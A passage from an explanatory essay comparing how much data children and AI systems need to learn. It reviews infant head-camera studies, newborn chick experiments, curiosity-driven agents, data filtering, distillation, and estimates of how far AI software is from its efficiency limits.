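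The model did much worse with pictures of single objects on a white background, scoring 34.7 percent compared with CLIP's 99.4 percent. This suggests that much of what it had learned about a word applied only to the child's own surroundings. Brenden Lake, who led the research, told Scientific American that today's models get more data than they need to make meaningful generalisations. His experiment supports this for matching common nouns to pictures, but it did not test whether the model could form sentences.

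Vong and Lake (2025, *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*) repeated the experiment with about 500 hours of video from three children. On a new test with 41 categories, models trained on each child's recordings scored 51, 49 and 43 percent. The child whose model scored lowest often wore the camera while the parents discussed something that wasn't in view. On the original test, training on 3.5 times as much data raised the score to just 63.2 percent. But even CLIP scores only 66.7 percent on that test, which left little room for improvement.

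### Infant video against captions

Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, compared infant video directly with other training data. They used 863 hours from BabyView, a collection of head-camera recordings of young children, as well as video from cameras worn by adults, instructional videos, and pictures with written captions. First they measured how closely the words in each collection matched the pictures:

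A = JSD(P ‖ Q) = H(½P + ½Q) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

CLIP gives each pair of a picture and a text a similarity score. P is the distribution of these scores for the real pairs, and Q is their distribution after the texts are shuffled. H is entropy in bits, and JSD is Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. If the words have nothing to do with the pictures, shuffling doesn't change the distribution of scores, and A is 0. If shuffling always produces scores that no real pair could have, A is 1.

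Infant video scored 0.012 and captioned pictures 0.916. These values indicate how accurately someone could guess from a single similarity score whether it came from a real pair or a shuffled one. By standard bounds from information theory, the best possible guesser would be right at most 56 percent of the time with infant video and at least 96 percent with captioned pictures.

Lin and colleagues then trained two kinds of model on each collection, using roughly equal numbers of frames and utterances. CLIP+ learns by matching pictures with text, as Vong's model does, and also trains on pictures alone and text alone. LLaVA learns to produce the text that goes with a picture. Both started from vision and language networks trained only on the same type of material. The test had about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of sentence structure, and used only words from the model's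 training text. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Training data | Alignment | CLIP+ | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant video | 0.012 | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Video from cameras worn by adults | 0.017 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Instructional video | 0.193 | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Captioned pictures | 0.916 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

The original CLIP, trained on vastly more data, scored 78.8 percent. CLIP+ closed 57 percent of the gap between chance and that score when trained with captions, but only about an eighth of it when trained with infant video.

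These models learned almost nothing from infant video, although the same designs learned a fair amount from a similar quantity of captions. This is evidence against the simplest form of the data-and-interaction account, in which children learn quickly because their data are more instructive. If that were true, an ordinary model should also learn a lot from a child's data. Either the child's brain learns more from the same scenes, or the child receives something that the recording doesn't contain.

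Poor alignment is only part of the reason the models failed. Lin and colleagues deliberately mismatched a growing share of the captions, and CLIP+ scored as follows:

| Captions mismatched | CLIP+ score |
|---|---|
| None | 66.5 |
| 25 percent | 65.9 |
| 50 percent | 64.6 |
| 75 percent | 61.2 |
| All | 48.8 |

They conclude that alignment causes the differences. Alignment clearly matters, but CLIP+ still scored 61.2 when three-quarters of the captions were wrong, far more than it did with infant video, so the video must have other drawbacks too. Its frames are often blurred or badly composed, they show the same few homes, and its utterances average half as many words as the captions. LLaVA was more sensitive to mismatches and fell to 50.9 with the same share of wrong captions.

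### What a recording leaves out

A child wearing a head camera turns towards whatever interests her, points at it and often gets an answer. A model trained on the recording did not choose any of those views and gets no answers, so it is in the same position as a yoked learner or the kitten in the gondola. Like Alison Gopnik, Vong and colleagues think that the child's behaviour helped their model by shaping the video, but they add that the model could not get other benefits of active learning.

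The model also gets less information than a human yoked learner would. The camera points where the child's forehead does, so it doesn't show exactly where she is looking. Transcripts leave out intonation, and still frames leave out most of the movement.

This reply explains why a child might learn more from her day than a model does from the video. It doesn't explain the difference between models trained on infant video and those trained on captions, since the latter didn't choose their pictures or get any answers either. The caption writers had already decided what in each picture was worth mentioning. A child has to work this out for herself or rely on a parent's gaze and gestures.

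### Learning to see first

A model that can't yet recognise a cup will struggle to learn the word for it. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, separated learning to see from learning words by giving models fully trained vision networks. All the models then learned words from infant video, using up to 2,441 hours from 48 children. Some of the vision networks had been trained on the same kind of video, and others on about 1.7 billion images from the web.

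In a test on 60 common objects, the model with the best web-trained vision chose the right picture out of four 81.6 percent of the time. Models with infant-trained vision did far worse at every amount of data, even when the test pictures came from infant video. This test is easier than the one Lin and colleagues used, which included rare words and grammar, but the result still shows that infant video contains enough information to teach many common nouns if the learner can already see well.

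Most of that information came from a small part of the speech. An AI model classified only about 10 percent of the utterances as referring to something in the frame, and a check against human judgements suggests the true figure is about 16 percent. Training on only the utterances that the AI model had picked out raised the score to 88.8 percent. A toddler who can tell when someone is talking about something in front of her could save a lot of effort by paying attention mainly to those remarks. The other utterances were still useful, because they brought the trained model's representation of which words are related closer to human judgements.

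Frank and colleagues also compared the models with children's progress. Their video adds up to about seven months of a child's waking life, assuming 4,000 waking hours a year. One-year-olds have had more experience than that, yet parents report that they know few of the test words. The model with web-trained vision was therefore ahead of them, but children learned much faster in their second year. The comparison favors the model, because its vision was trained on 1.7 billion images, and a child who saw a new image every waking second would need about 118 years to see that many. Parents can also miss words that an infant understands but doesn't say.

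A better algorithm may be able to learn to see from infant video alone. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes the Zero-shot World Model, a network that gets one complete video frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the network has to use the few patches of the later frame to work out what moved. To find an object after training, the researchers move one small patch of a picture and see which other parts the network moves with it. If the network moves the rest of a cup but not the table, it has picked out the cup.

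After training on 868 hours of infant video, this model could tell which of two points was farther away more than 90 percent of the time. It was nearly as good at finding objects as some systems that learned from outlines drawn by people. It did about as well on most tasks after training on only 132 hours of video from a single child. On tests of how objects move when a hand pushes or lifts them, it did better than V-JEPA2, a leading video model, did when trained on the same infant video.

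This comparison changed the learner but not the data, so the result supports the algorithm account. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the other models weren't built to answer such questions directly. Aw and colleagues acknowledge that poor scores don't mean those models learned nothing useful. Their paper's main tests are about vision, so they don't show whether the same approach would help a model learn words.

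Unlike children, most of these models go through shuffled recordings many times. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, trained a model in a single pass through one child's recordings, in the order they were made. The model stored earlier examples and learned from them again. It did better than other single-pass methods and came much closer to the results of repeated training, so a network can learn some words without going through the whole collection hundreds of times.

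### Whether pictures improve language learning

If sight makes children much more efficient at learning language, adding pictures should help a small language model. Lin and colleagues tested their language networks on grammar and word meaning before and after training them with pictures. With infant video, the score fell from 72.4 to 71.4 for the network used in CLIP+ and from 58.8 to 54.6 for the one used in LLaVA. The only improvement, from 76.2 to 76.4 with captioned pictures, was too small to be meaningful. Pictures gave essentially no benefit even on a test of words for visible properties.

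Other results are only slightly more encouraging. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas found in 2024 that pictures helped models learn word meanings from very little text, but the benefit often disappeared once the models could learn from how words occur together. That year's BabyLM Challenge had a track for models trained on both text and pictures, and no entry beat the organisers' baselines.

In Frank and colleagues' study, the model's estimates of which nouns are related had a correlation of up to 0.31 with people's judgements, compared with up to 0.45 for a simpler model that used only the words. The estimates learned from pictures still matched people's judgements to some extent after the researchers allowed for what the words alone could explain. Pictures therefore add information, but current methods are poor at using it to improve a model's language. These results fit the evidence that blind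 children learn to talk after some delay, but don't show how much a child gains from seeing, touching and using the things people talk about.

### The same visual diet for chicks and networks

Researchers can control everything a newly hatched chick sees, which nobody can do with a child. Chicks can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. Justin Wood and colleagues raise them in chambers where the only object they see is animated on a screen. The chicks become attached to this object and later approach it rather than an unfamiliar one, so the researchers can test whether they recognise it from new angles.

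*Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that chicks learn to recognise objects after seeing a single object from a limited range of views, while machines typically need thousands to millions of labelled pictures. But the chicks and machines get very different data. A chick that spends days with one object watches it turn and collects a huge number of closely related views.

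Wood's group then built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around, and trained networks on those images. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) used convolutional networks, a standard design for vision. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) used transformers that learned without labels, by treating views close together in time as views of the same thing. Both kinds of network could recognise objects from new angles, as the chicks could.

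On this task, most of the apparent gap came from comparing learners with different data. The network did have some help, because the researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled examples to read out its answers, whereas the chick walked towards the object it knew. Recognising one object is also a much smaller problem than learning a language.

Chicks depend on the quality of their data too. In 2016, Wood and colleagues reported that chicks had trouble recognising an object from new angles if they had been raised seeing its views change abruptly instead of smoothly. An algorithm that learns by linking successive views works well only if the world changes gradually, as it normally does for a chick. It is therefore hard to credit either the data or the algorithm alone when a chick learns from less data, because that depends on how well the two fit together.

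### Rewarding curiosity

Artificial agents can choose their own data, which a model trained on recordings can't. An agent that learns by reinforcement tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. If the only reward is at the end of a long maze, an agent that moves at random may never find it. A curiosity reward gives it something to learn from along the way. In a 2017 version by Pathak and colleagues, the agent predicts what it will see next and gets an extra reward for being wrong:

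total reward = reward from the task + β × (prediction − what happened)²

Here β sets how much curiosity counts. Once the agent can predict what happens in one room, that room stops giving a reward, so the agent does better by going elsewhere. Pathak's agent learns which features of the scene help it work out what action it has just taken, then predicts only those features rather than every pixel. Leaves blowing in the wind are hard to predict, but they don't depend on the agent's actions, so it mostly ignores them.

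This doesn't work if the agent controls the source of the randomness. In 2018, Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel. Each change produced another unpredictable picture, and the agent explored the rest of the maze much more slowly.

In 2020, Kim and colleagues instead rewarded an agent for learning progress, which meant making better predictions than an older version of itself. The agent could look around a simulated room where some objects moved in patterns and others moved at random. It spent more time on complicated patterns that it could learn, and it learned to predict the room better than agents with other curiosity rewards. The agents differed in how they decided where to look, so this is good evidence that well-directed attention improves a learner's data.

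### Children and agents in the same environments

Comparing children and agents directly requires giving them the same things to explore. Kosoy and colleagues did this in 2022 with a simulated machine that lights up when the right block or combination of blocks is on it. Children's experiments differed considerably from those of an agent that always chose the most informative test. This is a reason not to assume that children learn efficiently because they choose ideal tests.

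In 2023, Du and colleagues had adults, children and agents explore Crafter, a simple survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. People who visited a wider variety of situations tended to make more progress, and so did people who kept more options open for influencing what happened next. Information gain, a common basis for curiosity rewards, was not consistently related to progress. Early evidence also suggested that children explored better when they talked to themselves about their goals.

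Curiosity rewards usually assign a value to each new situation, but a child can choose a goal, such as building a bridge, and then look for what she needs. These studies are correlational or compare styles of exploration, so they don't estimate how much less data an agent would need if it explored like a child.

### Learning Atari games in two hours

Atari games provide a better measure of how much data an agent needs. In 2015, DeepMind's program DQN played each game for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. The professional tester who provided the human scores had practised each game for about two hours. A later benchmark therefore gave agents only 400,000 frames per game, or slightly less than two hours of play.

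Across 26 games, EfficientZero (Ye and colleagues, 2021) had a median score of 109 percent of the tester's, with random play counted as zero. DQN needed 500 times as much play to perform comparably. EfficientZero learns a model of the game that predicts the consequences of its actions, and it tries out sequences of moves in that model before making one. In 2023, an agent built by Schwarzer and colleagues reached a similar level without such planning, by using a larger network and learning from each moment of play many times.

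DQN could also choose its own moves, so having control doesn't explain why EfficientZero needed less data. Better algorithms reduced the data needed by a factor of several hundred, far more than choosing examples did for adults in simple laboratory tasks. But DQN was an early and inefficient method, and there is no reason to expect another reduction of this size. A median of 109 percent means that EfficientZero still did worse than the tester in many of the games.

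Agents still need much more practice in larger worlds. Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that their agent Dreamer had learned to find diamonds in the building game Minecraft without human examples. It did so within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at normal speed. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, although they already know how to use the game's tools.

### What players already know

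In the experiment by Dubey and colleagues, people slowed sharply when a game's familiar cues disappeared, but they could manage fairly well without knowing what an object was for. They had more trouble when they couldn't tell objects from the background, or when things that looked alike no longer behaved alike.

In a smaller version of the game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the curious program needed about four million. After the researchers redrew the objects to look unfamiliar, people needed 6,500 and the program still needed about four million. This reduced the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. Much of the difference remained, but people could still use much of what they already knew, such as that a game has a goal and that they probably control one of the figures.

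Tsividis, Tenenbaum and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2021 and built some of this knowledge into a program called EMPA. It starts with the ideas that the world contains objects, that some are agents with goals, and that events happen when objects touch. It writes possible rules for a new game as short computer programs, keeps those that fit its observations, and plans ways to test them. Across 90 Atari-style games, EMPA learned about as quickly as people did, often within minutes.

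EMPA had two advantages over people. It received a list of the objects and their positions, while people had to find and recognise the objects in the picture. The researchers had also written the games in much the same language that EMPA used for its hypotheses, so the right rules were always among those it could consider. People may have had to imagine a kind of rule they had never encountered.

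Even so, people learned much more slowly when they couldn't use their prior knowledge, and a program with such knowledge built in learned at nearly human speed. Prior knowledge is therefore a third source of efficiency, besides better data and a better learning algorithm. As with driving lessons, though, some of that knowledge comes from data the learner took in years earlier. Similarly, pretraining lets a language model learn later tasks from less data, but the pretraining itself still takes trillions of words.

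### A design that combines watching and acting

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes an architecture that combines learning by observation (System A) and learning by action (System B), with a controller (System M) that switches between them.

System A is meant to make trial and error more efficient. It would reduce pixels to a compact description of the scene, predict what each action would do, and use its own errors and uncertainty to generate a curiosity reward. System B would improve System A's data by moving the eyes, walking round an object or pushing it to see what happens. Dupoux and colleagues note that robots so far make little use of curiosity rewards.

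System M would monitor signals such as uncertainty, prediction errors, pain or a person's gaze, and use them to connect or disconnect the other parts, which would handle the images and movements. If an adult looked at the agent and pointed to something, System M could direct the agent's attention there and let it learn from a single demonstration. During rest, it could cut off the senses and replay memories. In current AI systems, engineers make most of these decisions when they collect data and plan the training.

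Dupoux and colleagues suggest that the rules of System M should stay fixed throughout the agent's life, as if evolution had supplied them. Finding good rules would require a second layer of learning, in which many agents each live a simulated life and a search process adjusts their starting design to favour those that do well. Each lifetime gives the search only one result, so it might take millions of lifetimes, each with millions of experiences. Designing an agent that learned as quickly as a child would then take an enormous amount of data, though the search would have to be done only once.

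The proposal includes no experiments, and its authors call it a blueprint. They think fully autonomous systems that can learn across many areas are probably decades away. As one test of progress, they suggest counting the hours of exposure an agent needs to learn a language as well as a child does.

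## What selected data and machine teachers save in large-scale AI training

Engineers can measure how much computation better training text saves by training the same large language model on two collections of text and comparing how much each takes to reach the same score. In the broadest comparison of this kind, six years of improvements to the text reduced the computation needed by about a factor of ten.

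### Old and new text, old and new models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on every combination of recipe and text. The oldest text was OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest was UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered with more sophisticated methods. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

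| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Reduction in computation for the same score |
|---|---|
| New text | 12-fold |
| New model recipe | 3.7-fold |
| Both | about 15-fold |

If the savings were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold. The actual figure is 15-fold, so the savings from the new text and the new recipe largely overlap. For a model that already has the new recipe, the new text would add only about a fourfold saving.

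These are savings in computation, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A 12-fold saving means 12 times fewer tokens if the model stays the same size, but only about 3.5 times fewer if the model and the training text shrink by the same factor.

The experiment was small. Its largest runs used 10^19 arithmetic operations, enough to train a model with about 300 million parameters on six billion tokens. The choice of tests also affected the result. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests used ordinary English prose. Patel and Han expect programming tests to give very different numbers.

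### When filtering stops helping

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi et al., 2025) reports a larger study of more than 500 models, each trained with up to 10^22 operations. The researchers selected web pages that resembled example questions from standard tests. Models trained on these pages needed 2.1 times less computation than models trained on text from a strong existing filter, and 4.7 times less than models trained without such selection. Models trained on pages selected to resemble 39 other tests still did at least as well as those trained with existing filters, so the saving doesn't come only from choosing pages that resemble the tests used for scoring.

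Mizrahi and colleagues also found that larger training runs need lighter filtering. Keeping the top 3 percent of the text worked best at 10^20 operations, and they projected that keeping the top 30 percent would work best at 10^23. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports no clear trend and suggests that the projection explains the disagreement.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested which text is best for training when computation is not limited. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five filters, the strictest of which kept about 14 million tokens. They then trained models of many sizes on many passes over the text. The smallest models did better with most of the filters, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered text. These larger models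 even benefited from extra pages whose words had been shuffled, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

This suggests that filters mainly save computation, and that a large network with little data, such as the brain, loses more when some of that data is thrown away. It doesn't show that a page of spam teaches as much as a page of an encyclopedia, because the models trained on filtered text had up to 48 times less text to learn from. Mohri and colleagues could add junk without removing anything, but a child's time is limited, so an hour of useless talk can take the place of an hour of useful talk.

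### Rewriting and repeating

Another way to improve text is to have a language model rewrite it. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes an experiment with 200 million tokens of web text, the amount Patel estimates a person takes in by adulthood. Adding up to 32 rephrased versions of each document raised data efficiency by a factor of 1.48. The improvement had levelled off, so more versions seemed unlikely to add much.

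*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 21 billion tokens. The average test score rose from 13.8 with ordinary web text to 16.8 when 60 to 80 percent of the text was rewritten. Rewriting also helped models with up to 6.2 billion parameters. Some original pages were still necessary for common sense and variety of language.

Repeating text also reduces how much new text a model needs. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), a model trained twice on the same 200 billion tokens did almost exactly as well as one trained on 400 billion different tokens. The 1.48-fold saving from rephrasing was in addition to this, because the comparison model had also trained on repeated text.

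Some useful training data isn't language. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial patterns before ordinary text, much as in the experiment with cellular automata. This reduced the ordinary text that a three-billion-parameter model needed by at least 21 billion tokens, about a fifth of the amount used in the study's longest runs. They found no consistent evidence for earlier researchers' view that such patterns prepare a model for grammar.

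### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small student model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher model. Ordinary training text gives only one correct next word at each position, which might be "cup" after "She poured the tea into a". A teacher could instead assign a probability of 60 percent to "cup", 15 percent to "mug" and almost nothing to "cloud", so the student learns something about mugs from a sentence that doesn't mention them.

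An early example was DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's performance but took 3 percent as much computation to train.

Such savings depend on how much data the student gets. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation worked better than ordinary training when text or computation was limited, but ordinary training caught up when there was enough of both. Improving the teacher eventually made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it well.

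### Grading the student's own attempts

A student model that only imitates its teacher's solutions doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning avoids this by rewarding the model's own correct attempts, but a single reward for a long solution doesn't show which step went wrong. Patel notes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models may attempt a task hundreds or thousands of times, while a human student would practise it once or twice.

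On-policy distillation combines the two methods. The student writes a solution, and the teacher then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The penalty for a token is

penalty = log P_student(token) − log P_teacher(token)

If the student gives a token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher gives it 1 percent, the penalty is log 50, or about 3.9. If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero. The student gets this feedback on every token it generates.

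In a competition mathematics test described in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a student model scored 60 percent after training on solutions to 400,000 problems. The researchers estimated that it would need solutions to about two million problems in total to reach 70 percent by imitation. With on-policy distillation, it reached 70 percent after about 77,000 more problems. This took one-ninth of the computation that further imitation would have needed, or one-thirtieth if the computation used to produce the teacher's solutions is included.

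The Qwen team at Alibaba had earlier reported a similar saving over reinforcement learning. Their model scored 74.4 percent after 1,800 processor-hours of on-policy distillation and 67.6 percent after 17,920 processor-hours of reinforcement learning. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the later result as independent confirmation, although both groups used Qwen models.

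In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab improved a model by reinforcement learning and then used it to teach a copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's level with 50 to 100 times less computation than the reinforcement learning had used. It could also come close to that level by practising on a single problem, with the teacher grading 5,120 attempts. The copy needed far fewer problems this way, but it had already learned a lot of mathematics from text, and the teacher's grades gave it information that the problem did not contain.

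### The data behind the teacher

These savings leave out what it took to train the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues include it in their estimate of the total computation, which in simplified form is

total = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and tokens, and S and T stand for student and teacher. The first term is the computation used to train the student, the second is that used to run the teacher on the student's text, and the third is that used to train the teacher. When Busbridge and colleagues counted all three, a single student always did worse than a model of the same size trained in the ordinary way with the same total computation. Distillation saves computation only if the teacher already exists or has other uses.

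Thinking Machines Lab's experiment shows the same thing on a small scale. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to produce the teacher, and a student trained by that teacher matched it in fewer than ten. Anyone starting without the teacher would have to run both the reinforcement learning and the student's training.

If a teacher model trained on ten trillion tokens has a thousand students, each student's share of the computation used to train the teacher is small. Distillation also reduces the data that each new model needs, but somebody still had to collect ten trillion tokens to train the teacher.

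Other ways of improving data can depend on earlier training too. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) selected useful web pages by running Llama models with up to 65 billion parameters on a sample of 600 million tokens. This took about 1.8 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/3,000 of the number used to train the largest of those models. A model that rewrites text also adds knowledge from its own training data, so even the modest saving from rephrasing may come partly from that knowledge.

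### What human teachers pass on

Human teachers also pass on knowledge that took far more experience to discover than it takes to learn. A child can learn to write numbers using the digits 0 to 9 in a few years, but people needed many centuries to develop the system, and the home signers in Nicaragua apparently never invented number words. Counting the words a child hears leaves out the experience of the people who discovered what those words convey.

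But a language model's training text also carries the experience of earlier generations, because people wrote most of it using knowledge they had learned from others. Counting that experience adds to the total for both children and models, so it could help explain why children need less data only if they receive it in a more useful form. A lesson fitted to one child might well teach more per word than a web page does, but no large-scale experiment has measured how much more.

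Inherited knowledge also explains some kinds of learning better than others. Thinking Machines Lab compares distillation to science, where a result that took years to find can be easy to explain, and contrasts it with sport, which people have to practise for themselves. First-language grammar is closer to sport, because most parents cannot state the rules they follow and rarely try to explain them to a toddler.

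The savings from machine teachers also can't be used to estimate the savings from human teachers, because a teacher model can grade every token its student writes, while a parent corrects a child only occasionally. In the BabyLM competition, where the teacher could send only text or a grade, small student models gained much less overall.

### Whether data or algorithms drive AI progress

Patel argues that data drive most AI progress. He points out that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed models by only about four months. Developers can copy a closed model's knowledge by training on its answers, but they can't copy its training methods that way. If most of the progress came from secret methods, he argues, catching up would be harder.

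The short lag is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model's answers reflect everything that made it good, including its learning algorithm. A competitor who trains a model on those answers can benefit from a better algorithm without knowing what it is. Algorithms themselves can also spread when laboratories publish some of their methods or researchers change jobs.

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, makes a similar argument from experience and admits that he offers little detailed evidence. His main example is Qwen3, which is far better than the older Llama 2 although their designs are nearly the same. He attributes the improvement to training text that closely matches the tasks people want models to do, and compares its effect to years of coaching for an exam. But Qwen3 was also trained on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with two trillion for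 Llama 2. Progress of this kind can improve models without making them more sample-efficient.

To settle the question, Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new text. Patel and Han did essentially this a year later, and their result supports him, at least for small models and multiple-choice tests.

Evidence for algorithms comes from a longer period. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for this by removing improvements from a modern model one at a time. Most of them, including better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters), saved less than a factor of two. Replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers saved much more,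 and the saving grew with the size of the training run. Projected to the budgets of 2023, their estimates multiply to

352 (transformers) × 3.7 (better division between parameters and text) × 2.6 (other changes) ≈ 3,400

This leaves a factor of about 6.5 for better data and everything else they did not count. Their projection extends far beyond the models they tested, which had at most 29 million parameters. They also did not test different training texts. They measured how well a model predicts text, which may miss much of the benefit of data chosen to improve its answers to questions.

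These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison left out the largest improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found. Patel and Han also note that many design changes matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, concludes that data quality and algorithms that work better at scale are both important, but doubts that either fully explains the rate of progress. Some estimates that try to exclude distilled models and artificial data still show very fast improvement.

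Better algorithms can also save computation without saving data. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million hours of processor time to train, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Epoch AI attributes the saving to design changes, including one that uses only some of the network's parameters for each token. But both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the saving did not bring DeepSeek-V3 closer to the amount of data a child learns from.

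### How much of the gap remains

Selected and rewritten text account for only a small part of the difference between children and models. If the 12-fold saving from newer text were entirely a saving in tokens, and the 1.48-fold saving from rephrasing multiplied it, a 100,000-fold gap would shrink to about 5,600-fold. If newer text reduced tokens only 3.5-fold, the gap would still be about 19,000-fold. The tenfold saving from GPT-BERT's design might reduce either figure further, but savings from text and design can overlap, as they did in Patel and Han's experiment.

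If a machine teacher made everything a model learns take 100 times less data, the gap would shrink to 1,000-fold, not counting the data used to train the teacher. So far, researchers have measured savings that large only for particular skills in models that had already trained on a great deal of text.

Most of these experiments selected or rewrote existing web text, so they don't show how much a model could learn from the best possible 100 million words, which might be far better than anything researchers have tried. But no published collection of that size has produced a model that can hold a conversation as well as a 13-year-old. Nor has anyone shown that the words an ordinary 13-year-old has heard are close to the best possible.

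## What each explanation implies for the limits of AI software

A person with an ordinary upbringing can become an expert in AI research after taking in a few hundred million words, so learning this efficiently is physically possible. Forecasters therefore use the brain as a benchmark to estimate how far AI software is from its effective limits, beyond which better algorithms and data can no longer raise performance on fixed hardware. Such limits must exist, since no program could make a pocket calculator perform as well as a human expert.

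### Comparing computation

Davidson and Houlden estimate this distance in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They compare learners by arithmetic operations instead of words, and put a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24 operations. A brain would do that many in 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, at 10^15 operations a second. Nobody knows the brain's true rate. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, which would put the lifetime total between 10^22 and 10^26.

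Davidson and Houlden compare the brain with a future AI system that can take over all the research at an AI company. By their definition, it could replace each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that training this system takes 10^28 operations, 10,000 times as many as the brain needs, but they allow for anything from 100 to 1 million times as many.

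The figure of 10^28 is a guess about a system nobody has built. Five months earlier, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) had assumed 10^29 in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, which makes the gap five orders of magnitude instead of four.

The gap in language data is much larger. Suppose that the system trains on 100 trillion tokens, which is within Patel's range for frontier models:

| | Person | AI system | Ratio |
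|---|---|---|---|
| Language received | 2 × 10^8 tokens | 10^14 tokens | 500,000 |
| Operations | 10^24 | 10^28 | 10,000 |
| Operations per token | 5 × 10^15 | 10^14 | 1/50 |

The brain does about 50 times as much computation for each word as a language model does, partly because it is a larger network and partly because it also uses computation for seeing, moving and sleeping. A laboratory that copied the brain exactly would therefore reduce the text it needs much more than the computation it needs.

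### Room for improvement beyond the brain

Davidson and Houlden then list seven ways in which a learner could be more efficient than a person. Three concern the data and four concern the brain's algorithm:

| Improvement | Type | Saving | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data for a network of the brain's size | data | 10 to 100,000-fold | 1 to 5 |
| More time spent on relevant material | data | 3 to 10-fold | 0.5 to 1 |
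| Better material | data | 3 to 300-fold | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | algorithm | 3 to 100-fold | 0.5 to 2 |
| Combining the best of human variation | algorithm | 3 to 10-fold | 0.5 to 1 |
| A better learning method than evolution found | algorithm | 3 to 30-fold | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Direct communication between copies | algorithm | 3 to 10-fold | 0.5 to 1 |

The data improvements add up to between 2 and 8.5 orders of magnitude, and the algorithm improvements to between 2 and 5.5. Together they total 4 to 14, but Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10 because 14 seems extremely high to them and some of the savings may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between the AI system and the brain gives 6 to 16.

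Signals travel slowly through the brain, and each synapse changes according to what happens near it, while a training program can adjust every parameter in a network at once. The item "human variation" refers to genetic differences in ability, which a designer could in principle combine and extend. Communication between copies fits the list poorly because it makes a group more capable without changing how any one member learns. The item on relevant material is there because an AI researcher spends at most eight hours a day learning about AI, and has also spent time on subjects such as poetry and history. Some of the time she spent on other things may still have been useful, since she also had to learn to see, talk and reason.

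The largest item comes from the Chinchilla formula, which recommends about 20 training tokens for each parameter. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, and Davidson and Houlden count one data point per second for 30 years, or about 10^9. By the formula's standard, it should get two million times as much data. Using the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted (A = 406.4 and B = 410.7), we can work out the cheapest way for an artificial network to reach the same loss as one with the brain's size and data:

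| | Brain's size and data | Cheapest network with the same loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10^14 | 2.6 × 10^8 | 390,000 times fewer |
| Data points | 10^9 | 8.4 × 10^9 | 8.4 times more |
| Operations | 6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^19 | 47,000 times fewer |

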